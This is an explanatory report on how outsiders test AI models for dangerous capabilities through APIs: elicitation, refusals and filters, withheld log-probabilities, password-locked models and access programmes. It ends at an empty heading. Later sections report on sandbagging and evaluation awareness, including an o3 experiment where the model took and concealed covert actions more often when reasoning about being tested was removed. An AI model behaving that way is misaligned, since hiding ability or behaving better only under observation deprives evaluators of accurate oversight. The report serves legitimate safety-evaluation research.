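# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities through an API: what outsiders can and cannot find

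## What is API-only access, and what is a dangerous-capability test trying to measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do harm on a large scale, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them before release. Outsiders test them too, but most have no direct access to the model. They use an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts text over the internet, runs the model on the company's servers and sends back a reply.

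API-only access means an outsider can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The company keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Some developers release their weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and change it. With a closed model, an outsider has to work out what the model can do from its replies alone.

### What happens to a prompt

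Suppose a tester asks a hosted model about a toxic chemical. The question is first combined with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the model's role and limits. API customers usually write this prompt, though the provider can add lines they never see. An input filter, normally a separate, smaller program, then checks the request for signs of misuse and can block it.

If the request gets through, the model produces its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. The server turns those scores into probabilities:

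p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice is. The server draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, are useful to researchers because they show how close the model came to an answer it did not give. Many recent models generate a long stretch of reasoning in this way, called the chain of thought, before they start on the answer. An output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off, and the reply is whatever text gets through.

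The caller sees the prompt and the response but little of what happens in between. No setting on Anthropic's models returns the raw chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers can get a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models they must request it. Log-probabilities are also unavailable on some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for log-probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra.

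The filters are a little easier to detect. Anthropic's classifiers check inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that they sometimes stop legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier stops a request before any output, the API returns a normal response with no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "bio" or "cyber", so a tester can count these refusals. But customers can have such requests passed automatically to another model, sometimes a less capable one, and for about an hour afterwards the rest of that conversation may go straight to that model. The response names the model that answered, and a tester who doesn't check that field will attribute the weaker model's mistakes to the stronger one.

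Providers also act on the account as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for GPT-5 and later models, describes increasingly severe responses to risky requests: a delayed reply while further checks run, an error, a block on one user, and a block on the whole organisation. OpenAI singles out suspicious biological and chemical activity, and has parallel rules for cyber requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Two testers can therefore send the same prompt to the same model and get different behaviour because OpenAI rates their accounts differently.

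### The model and the system around it

Dangerous-capability testers usually want to know what the model itself can do, rather than how the public service behaves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this kind of assessment as testing whether a model can enable large-scale harm before safety measures are in place. It treats the testing of those safety measures as a separate job. It also distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network, from the system, meaning the network plus its interface, filters and settings. A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure the model, but a person with an API account interacts with the system.

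What a model could do with its safeguards off matters even if the public only ever uses it with them on. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave three reasons in its guidelines for testers. First, someone may steal the weights, or an employee may alter the model. Second, a popular model will have many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what they will get it to do with clever prompting and tooling. Third, a developer could have tuned the model to fail the test's specific tasks while it keeps most of the underlying skill.

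Dangerous-capability tests in biology may consist of expert-written questions about laboratory work. In computer security, the model often has to break into a practice system or turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which covers a model that can find unknown flaws and build working exploits across many well-protected systems without human help. Part of the evidence came from a set of 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The published scores come from Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work, and OpenAI notes that they do not describe the default production set-up. An outsider who ran the same tasks on an ordinary account would presumably get a lower score, even though the model is just as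 capable.

### Cannot, will not, not found

A model may do badly on a dangerous-capability test for three reasons. It may lack the ability. It may have the ability, but refusal training or a filter may block the answer. Or the tester may have missed the ability by using a poor prompt, leaving out a tool or stopping after too few tries. Only the first reason should reassure anyone. In the other two cases the model has a latent capability, which is something it can do under some prompt, tool set-up or small amount of training, whether or not a test has shown it.

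METR's guidelines ask testers to sort failures along similar lines. "Spurious" failures, such as ethical refusals, software bugs and bad tooling, are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's skill. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall in between. They are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, like checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of its token budget. METR advises testers to fix spurious failures and rerun the task, patch over them, or count the run as a success. The categories deserve some caution, because METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

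In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, a model solves 30, refuses 25, fails 15 because the testing software cut off the instructions, and reasons its way to a wrong answer on the other 30. Its raw score is 30%, but its actual ability on this test could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the 40 refused and cut-off tasks it would otherwise have solved. A tester with an API account can fix the cut-off instructions and rerun those 15 tasks. The refusals are harder to resolve. METR expects that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on a modest set of examples) would remove most refusals, but a tester who can only send prompts has to reword the request or guess how the model would have done.

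The replies make the three causes easy to tell apart in some cases and nearly impossible in others. Anthropic's filters now label their refusals, and a refusal by the model itself is usually recognizable. But a model that is sandbagging, performing below its real ability in a test, gives a wrong answer that looks like any other wrong answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raw chain of thought can help separate refusals and apparent underperformance from a true limit, and that seeing the system prompt can show whether an instruction caused the failure. Anthropic's public API withholds the raw chain of thought.

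### Elicitation, and the gap it leaves

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They are prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it tools such as a command line, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and using agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model work through a task in steps. Fine-tuning is another technique, if the tester has access to it. The institute cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

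The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation, and it can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory-overflow flaws in a security benchmark. A different team then gave the same model a better scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The first test had missed nearly all of the model's ability to exploit these flaws.

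Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that a test can set a lower bound on a model's ability, since a success proves that the ability exists. A failure is only weak evidence that the ability is absent, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation has reached its best. But people making safety decisions would like an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve, and focuses on the assumptions that must hold for the bound to be good. Developers face the same problem as outsiders. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a company's own result as a lower bound too, which a third party with a better set-up or different hunches may beat.

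Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should try as hard as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that there is no clear place to stop, since some further improvement is always possible. METR's guidelines give a workable if arbitrary rule, under which testers fix every spurious failure and the five most important causes of failure on a set of practice tasks before running the real test. METR also suggests letting a second team try to beat the result, which seems the more convincing check.

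### From black box to white box

Some elicitation needs more than prompts, and a tester's access determines what else they can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that most later writers use. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access covers everything, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). The paper places "de facto white-box" access just below this, where a tester can run any process on the model through the developer's servers but cannot copy it.

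| What the tester can do | What that adds | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and sample replies | Question sets, hand-written probes, automated searches for better prompts | Black-box | Black-box |
| Read log-probabilities | How likely an answer was, even if it never came up | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Fine-tune on their own data | Training away refusals, bringing out dormant abilities | De facto white-box | Grey-box |
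| Alter activations | Changing the computation partway through | De facto white-box | White-box |
| Train with their own loss function (the formula that scores errors in training) | Control over what the training rewards | De facto white-box | White-box |
| Copy the weights | Running and changing the model in private | White-box | Not listed |

The two papers disagree about which level of access fine-tuning belongs to. Commercial services let customers fine-tune some closed models without seeing their internals, so the lower level fits it more naturally, and "grey-box" here includes fine-tuning of that kind. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is separate from these levels and covers documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues combine model access with this kind of information in three levels, AL1 to AL3.

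A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class access to one as black-box, along with permission to switch off the filters, because the tester still only sends prompts and reads replies. Yet testing a helpful-only model mostly rules out refusal as the reason for a poor score, which access to log-probabilities, one level higher, does not. A tester who uses a bad scaffold will still underestimate the model. A report that gives only the level of access, such as black-box, leaves out whether the model's safeguards were on.

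### Who the outsiders are

Contracted evaluators work by agreement with the developers, often before release. Hurel and colleagues name METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; and Irregular, which specialises in cyber tests. Government institutes do similar work. UK AISI says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

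Academics mostly use the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues warn that its safeguards can hide the limits of what a model can do, and that its caps on requests can leave too little data for a firm result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

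Contest entrants have the least access but are the most numerous. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade Research reports opening AI tracks at two hacking competitions, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000. The AI teams finished in the top 5% and top 10% respectively, and the prize money totalled $7,500. Palisade proposes such bounties as a cheap complement to safety organisations' in-house elicitation. Developers have also run open programmes, including OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public record showed, these too offered no more than black-box access and limited documentation.

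Contests rely on API access for largely practical reasons. An organiser who is not the developer has no deeper access to give. A developer could give it, but must consider who is entering. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning and access to the safety classifiers would give testers knowledge that could help an attacker if it leaked. The protections they recommend, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and staff screening, suit a few named contractors far better than several hundred strangers. A public API also lets everyone start on the same day with the same model, and lets the judges rerun a winning entry.

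The drawback is that contest entrants work with the production safeguards switched on. This is manageable for hacking contests, since their puzzles are legal and resemble ordinary security practice, although Anthropic warns that harmless security work sometimes triggers its cyber filter. An open contest to get models to help with dangerous pathogens would trigger the biology filters and lead to account bans. OpenAI has a special access programme for legitimate life-science work that needs a less restricted model, and applicants must meet its criteria.

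## Why can testing through prompts miss an ability the model has?

A test can set only a lower bound on a model's ability, as Barnett and Thiergart concluded. A model's score depends on the elicitation method, which covers the prompt, the tools, the number of tries and any extra training. The model's full ability is the highest score it could get under any method anyone could use, but a tester reports the highest score from only the methods they tried. That reported score can't exceed the full ability, and trying another method can raise it but never lower it.

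Passing a test usually shows that a model has the ability, with two small exceptions. Scores vary between runs, so a lucky run can overstate what the model can do. A model that has memorised the answers to a public test will also pass it, even if it can't do anything outside that test. Testers deal with both by repeating tasks and keeping their questions private. They can then mostly trust a success, but they still need to work out why a model failed.

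### Too many prompts to try

There are too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) experimented on small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Even a 20-token prompt for these models can take more than 10^93 forms, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so testers write ones that look relevant instead of picking at random. Casper and colleagues argue that this reliance on hunches makes black-box testing unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input). Relying on hunches also makes results depend on who wrote the prompts and built the scaffold, as the GPT-4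 Turbo case showed.

Someone with access to the model's internals can use them to guide the search. Wu and Hilton measured how much this helps in estimating how often a random input makes a model produce a chosen token. They used models of one, two and four layers that always give the same output for the same input. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true frequencies, and picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Then they gave each estimation method 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling almost never finds a token that comes up once in a million inputs or less, so it can't tell a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event.

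The best methods used importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the ordinary distribution p, the tester draws them from a distribution q that favours inputs likely to produce the rare output, and corrects for the favouritism by weighting each hit:

Pr(rare output) = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the output appears, 0 if not)]

Suppose one input triggers the output and turns up once in a million draws from the original distribution, p. If a substitute distribution, q, produces that input once in ten draws, 1,000 draws will give about 100 hits. Each hit gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, so the average comes out at one in a million. The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which indicate how swapping one token for another would change the target's score. Another approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's logits and extended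 it into the tail, did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. An API tester who sees only text can use neither approach. The experiment used tiny models and mostly nonsensical inputs, so it is better evidence of how much access to gradients and logits helps than of what would work on a frontier model.

### Rare successes

Even with the right prompt, a tester may miss an ability by trying the prompt too few times. Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can fail many times and then succeed.

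Say a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 10,000 tries. The chance that a tester sees no success in 1,000 tries is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.905

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 10,000 tries on average, and a tester tries 1,000 times. About 90% of the time, the tester will see no successes. If users then make a million tries, they can expect about 100 successes.

The same arithmetic also gives an upper limit on the success rate when a tester sees no successes in n tries. The highest rate p that would still produce that result 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A thousand tries without a success therefore put the limit at about 0.3%, and a model with that rate would succeed about 3,000 times in a million tries. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tries without a success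 on that one task, and the limit still applies only to that prompt and set-up.

An average success rate can also hide a prompt that works far more often than the rest. If 999 prompts never work and one works a tenth of the time, the average is one in 10,000, but anyone who finds the one that works will succeed in about ten tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, presents a forecasting method that accounts for these differences between prompts. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. In larger and larger samples of queries, the researchers found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability roughly follows a power law in the number of queries.

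The success rate of the best query can rise quickly as a tester tries more queries. Suppose the best of 100 queries works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 100. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent, from 10^−4 to 10^−2. If the pattern holds, the best of 10,000 queries will work once in ten tries, and the best of 100,000 about one time in three. A tester who stopped at 100 queries would have had no hint of this from counting successes.

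Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in a small test set and extended it. They asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000. On these questions, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for a sample a hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when the subject is weapons. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, but determined attackers change their queries when they fail, a case the paper leaves open.

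Evaluators often divide a long job, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and run it a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude if every run fails. In its example, the agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole job. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support that conclusion for a campaign of 169 attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, they support it for only 10 attempts.

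The risk grows faster with more attempts when failure doesn't wipe out progress. With k milestones, a small success chance p at each, and B attempts, the probability of finishing is roughly B × p^k when failure wipes out all progress, and (B × p)^k / k! when it wipes out none. For p = 0.001, B = 100 and k = 4, that is one in ten billion against about four in a million. Real attacks are often closer to the second case, since an intruder who has stolen a password doesn't have to steal it again. The calculation also holds only if the agent's chances from the prepared states are at least as good as they would be at any point in a real attack, and the test can't check that.

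### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities offer a way round some of this waiting. The probability that a model will write a particular answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the earlier tokens in place. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A tester would need about 170,000 samples on average to see that answer. With access to log-probabilities, the tester could instead run the model once on the answer and add up the ten tokens' log-probabilities to get −12.04, the natural log of that probability.

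Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their experiments, and acknowledged that it gives the probability of only one exact wording. Instructions that list two ingredients in a different order may be just as correct, but their probability isn't counted. The researchers also tried a looser measure, the probability that the model writes one informative keyword once it has written the words leading up to it. This probability is higher, but it assumes that an attacker can get the model to write those earlier words. To measure correct answers in general, they had to return to sampling, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, and they used a smaller model because of the cost.

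Testers can measure the probability a model gives to the right answer only if they already know that answer. That works for a chemistry question but not for an exploit that nobody has written yet. A low probability also doesn't show that the model doesn't know the answer, since refusal training lowers the probability of a dangerous answer either way.

Reasoning models make matters worse. The model writes a long chain of thought c before its answer, so the real probability of the answer is a sum over every chain it might have written:

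P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

Nobody can compute that sum directly. A log-probability read at the end of one chain gives only P(y | x, c), which may be near 1 even if the model rarely reasons its way to y. The tester still has to sample chains, so log-probabilities are most useful for short factual answers. Charnock and colleagues still consider them valuable because they let evaluators estimate a model's performance with less random variation than counting right and wrong answers does.

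### Refusals and filters look like inability

A refusal usually scores the same as a wrong answer unless someone checks for refusals. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that shows how misleading this can be. They started with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from the WMDP-Chem benchmark, which cover knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and gave those to the same models.

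OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of chemistry, each answering 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. But o1 complied with only 10–15% of the open-ended requests, while GPT-4o complied with about half. A tester who had only the open-ended requests would have concluded that GPT-4o was much more dangerous than o1. That was true for ordinary users of the chat product, but the test badly underestimated what o1 knew.

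The multiple-choice trick is useful, and anyone with an API account can use it. But recognising the right option is easier than producing it, and a chemistry quiz is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. The models tested are also old now. Refusals can affect developers' own tests too. Bowen and colleagues found persistent refusals even in Meta's cyber tests of its Llama models, which the company described as run "without guardrails".

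Filters outside the model can also hide an ability, because an API tester can't study the two separately. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos does not. Anyone can buy access to Fable, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. An outsider who tests Fable on hazardous subjects may therefore underestimate the capabilities it shares with Mythos, and can't tell by how much.

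Fallback models can make this harder to notice in published scores. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index in a configuration that fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 itself came second, four points behind. Presumably few of the general knowledge and coding requests went to the fallback, so the ranking is still valid. On a biology test, however, the weaker model could end up answering most of the questions.

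### What the main APIs withhold

The strongest commercial models no longer offer several controls that would help a tester. The situation at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 is as follows, based on OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* and Anthropic's notes on neighbouring models.

| Control | What a tester would do with it | Status |
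|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Measure rare answers without waiting for them | Unavailable on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Temperature and top_p (a cut-off that drops unlikely tokens) | Make replies more or less varied | No custom values on GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Raw chain of thought | Tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a mistake | Never returned on Fable 5; by default the field comes back empty (Anthropic) |
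| Prefilling, or writing the first words of the reply | See how the model continues a given answer | Returns an error on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Forcing a tool call | Make an agent take a step so that the next one can be tested | Returns an error on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Turning reasoning off | Compare ability with and without it | Returns an error on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
| Rewriting earlier turns | Restart a run from an altered history | Invalidates the model's stored reasoning on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |

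The companies have commercial reasons for much of this. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can give away details of a model's architecture. Anthropic allows the reasoning carried from turn to turn to be used only in the conversation that produced it. It applied this rule to new accounts first because they are where it sees the most abuse related to distillation (training a rival model on another model's output). The rule covers every API account on Fable 5.2, its newest public model. This restriction also hinders honest testers, because the milestone method depends on starting an agent from a prepared state halfway through a task. On these models, the tester can write up the history but can't supply the reasoning that went with it.

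The availability of log-probabilities is also inconsistent and hard to track from outside. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer reported errors when requesting them from GPT-5.2, and another could not reproduce the problem. A third message quoted an error stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

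Testers also may not know which model they are testing. OpenAI's API name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed that model in August, October and November 2026. Two tests of chat-latest a few weeks apart may therefore be tests of different models. Fixed versions avoid this problem until they are shut down. OpenAI set shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for several GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 versions, after which nobody outside the company could rerun an old test on them.

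A bug in the service can also hide an ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed an error in how the service encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. The company advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on, say, reading laboratory photographs in those three days presumably recorded an inability caused by the service rather than the models. OpenAI announced this fix, but outsiders have no way of knowing about changes that a company doesn't announce.

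Cost and rate limits restrict how many times an outsider can try a task. Putting an upper limit of one in 10,000 on a model's success rate at a task takes 30,000 tries, all of them failures. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, so if each try produces 10,000 tokens, the output alone would cost $15,000 for one task and $1.5 million for 100 tasks. OpenAI also raises customers' usage limits as they buy more credit and rejects traffic that grows too quickly. These obstacles would stop most university labs, but not a large, patient attacker, who can spread the tries over many accounts.

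### Terms of use, account bans and the safe harbour proposal

On the most hazardous subjects, usage rules limit what testers can ask. Someone testing whether a model would help make a pathogen sends much the same messages as someone who wants the pathogen. The major companies' usage policies prohibit requests for help with such weapons, and a company's automatic checks have little besides the messages and the account's record to tell the two people apart, so both face the escalating penalties described earlier. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that looks for signs of misalignment during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. A test of whether an agent would misbehave is likely to trigger it. Some hosts treat attempts to draw out the raw chain of thought as possible policy breaches in themselves.

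An evaluator with a private set of hazardous questions also has to hand them to the company being evaluated. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' data retention on Fable 5.1 and turns away accounts without it unless they have special permission. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it keeps the data to manage malicious activity, not for training. Casper and colleagues worry about such disclosure in general, because a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's behaviour on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

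In March 2024 a group led by the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies give good-faith safety research two protections, and more than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for them. The technical safe harbour matters more for dangerous-capability tests, because few researchers have been sued, but a suspended account ends a study at once.

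The proposal has produced few results. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a related request for an exemption that would have let researchers bypass technical protections on generative AI systems to study their flaws. It reasoned in part that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. That left the matter to the companies, as the proposal had.

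Vetted access has grown since 2024. OpenAI's Daybreak programme now has two tiers for defensive security work, and the more permissive one, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. OpenAI's life-science model, GPT-6 Rosalind, is available to approved organisations for their own internal research. Anthropic has Project Glasswing. These programmes are an improvement because they let some qualified people do work that would be blocked on an ordinary account. But they admit people the company has chosen, for purposes it has listed, whereas a safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the rules, including critics. Independent testing of how dangerous a model is doesn't obviously fall under "internal research" or the protection of one's own systems.

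### Models that recognise a test

The last cause is what researchers call evaluation awareness. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do.

The clearest evidence in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) comes from an experiment in which Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited the o3 model's chain of thought. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (steps the model took and concealed) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test that prompted such thoughts would therefore have made o3 look better behaved than it was.

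A model's chain of thought sometimes includes the suspicion that it is being tested, and a reader of the raw text can count these cases, but often the suspicion isn't written down. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular idea in a model's activations, and a tool that translates activations into words. It found signs of unwritten test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

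A tester who has only prompts can't do any of these things. The API doesn't return the raw reasoning, so the tester can't see even the 0.8% unless it appears in a summary. It makes sense to make the test look more like ordinary use, but the tester can't measure whether the disguise worked.

Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. This goes beyond what the o3 experiment showed, because the experiment measured how often a model misbehaved, while dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do. A model that behaves better under observation doesn't necessarily hide what it knows about chemistry. Apollo does report seeing models strategically underperform on capability tests, but in scenarios it built to give them a reason to. It is much less clear how often this happens in routine biology or hacking tests,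 where the prompt gives no such reason. Apollo also earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends. Its experiments are still sound, and a black-box tester can't rule out that evaluation awareness affected the results.

### Doesn't every test give only a lower bound?

Other testing methods can miss abilities too, which is the best objection to singling out prompts. A gradient search can get stuck, and someone who fine-tunes a model can choose the wrong data. Wu and Hilton admit that their importance sampling will probably fail wherever inputs that trigger the behaviour are hard to find. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation in general can miss a behaviour by searching in the wrong place, and can also find cases too rare ever to matter. Bowen and colleagues accept that evaluations may underestimate models, with or without safeguards in place, and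 advise decision-makers to treat the results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, and it can be close to the true level or far below it. Someone with the weights can use every method open to an API tester, as well as others, so given equal effort and skill, their best score will be at least as high. But effort is often unequal, and many contestants working through an API for months may well get a higher score than two evaluators with full access for a week.

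Deeper access also helps testers set the safety margin. Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks, and a tester then trains away its refusals and fine-tunes it on similar problems. If the score rises only to 32%, the tester has some reason to think a modest margin is enough. If it jumps to 60%, the first score greatly understated the model's ability. A tester limited to the API would see 30% in both cases and have to guess how large the margin should be.

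How much that guess matters depends on what an attacker could do. Attackers who will only ever have an API account have the same tools as the outside tester, and their advantage is mainly in numbers and persistence. Someone who steals the weights has more tools than the tester, because they can retrain the model at leisure.

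## When an ability is known to be hidden, how much of it does prompting recover?

A tester who gets a low score usually can't check it, because nobody knows what the model's full score would be. Some researchers get round this by hiding an ability on purpose. They take a model that can do a task, make it fail, and measure how much of the lost performance each elicitation method brings back:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hidden) / (full score − score while hidden)

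If a model normally scores 70%, drops to 30% when researchers hide the ability, and climbs to 50% with a better prompt, the prompt has recovered half of the loss. The recovered share can exceed 100%, since a method may improve the model in ways unrelated to the hiding.

In these experiments, prompting has recovered anywhere from almost none of a hidden ability to most of it. Fine-tuning has usually done better, though it has also sometimes failed badly.

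### Password-locked models

The standard design comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model does a task well only when a secret string appears in the prompt. To make one, the researchers trained a capable model on two sets of examples. One set paired ordinary questions with poor answers from a much weaker model. The other put the password around each question and paired it with a strong answer:

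training set = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

After this training, the model imitates the weak model by default and shows its real ability when it sees the password. The researchers can then try an elicitation method without the password and compare the model's score with the one it gets with the password.

The models had about 7 billion weights and were locked on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning many times over on a single good demonstration was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did not do much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is one letter, which carries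 much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

Demonstrations from one area of maths often restored a model's hidden ability in the other areas too, and this largely held even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that wasn't locked helped much less.

Poor demonstrations held the models back, however many there were. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a test in which Anthropic looked for dangerous knowledge in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on an earlier Claude's answers. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs answers marked right or wrong but no demonstrations. It often worked, but not when the locked model was so bad at the task that it rarely produced a right answer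 to reward, as happened with maths.

All of this is evidence about fine-tuning. The researchers took no special steps to make their locks resist clever prompts, and they call their models a poor fit for judging prompting methods. If a prompt opens a password-locked model, the prompt may have been good enough to recover a well-hidden ability, or the lock may have been weak against prompts.

### Multiple choice and code

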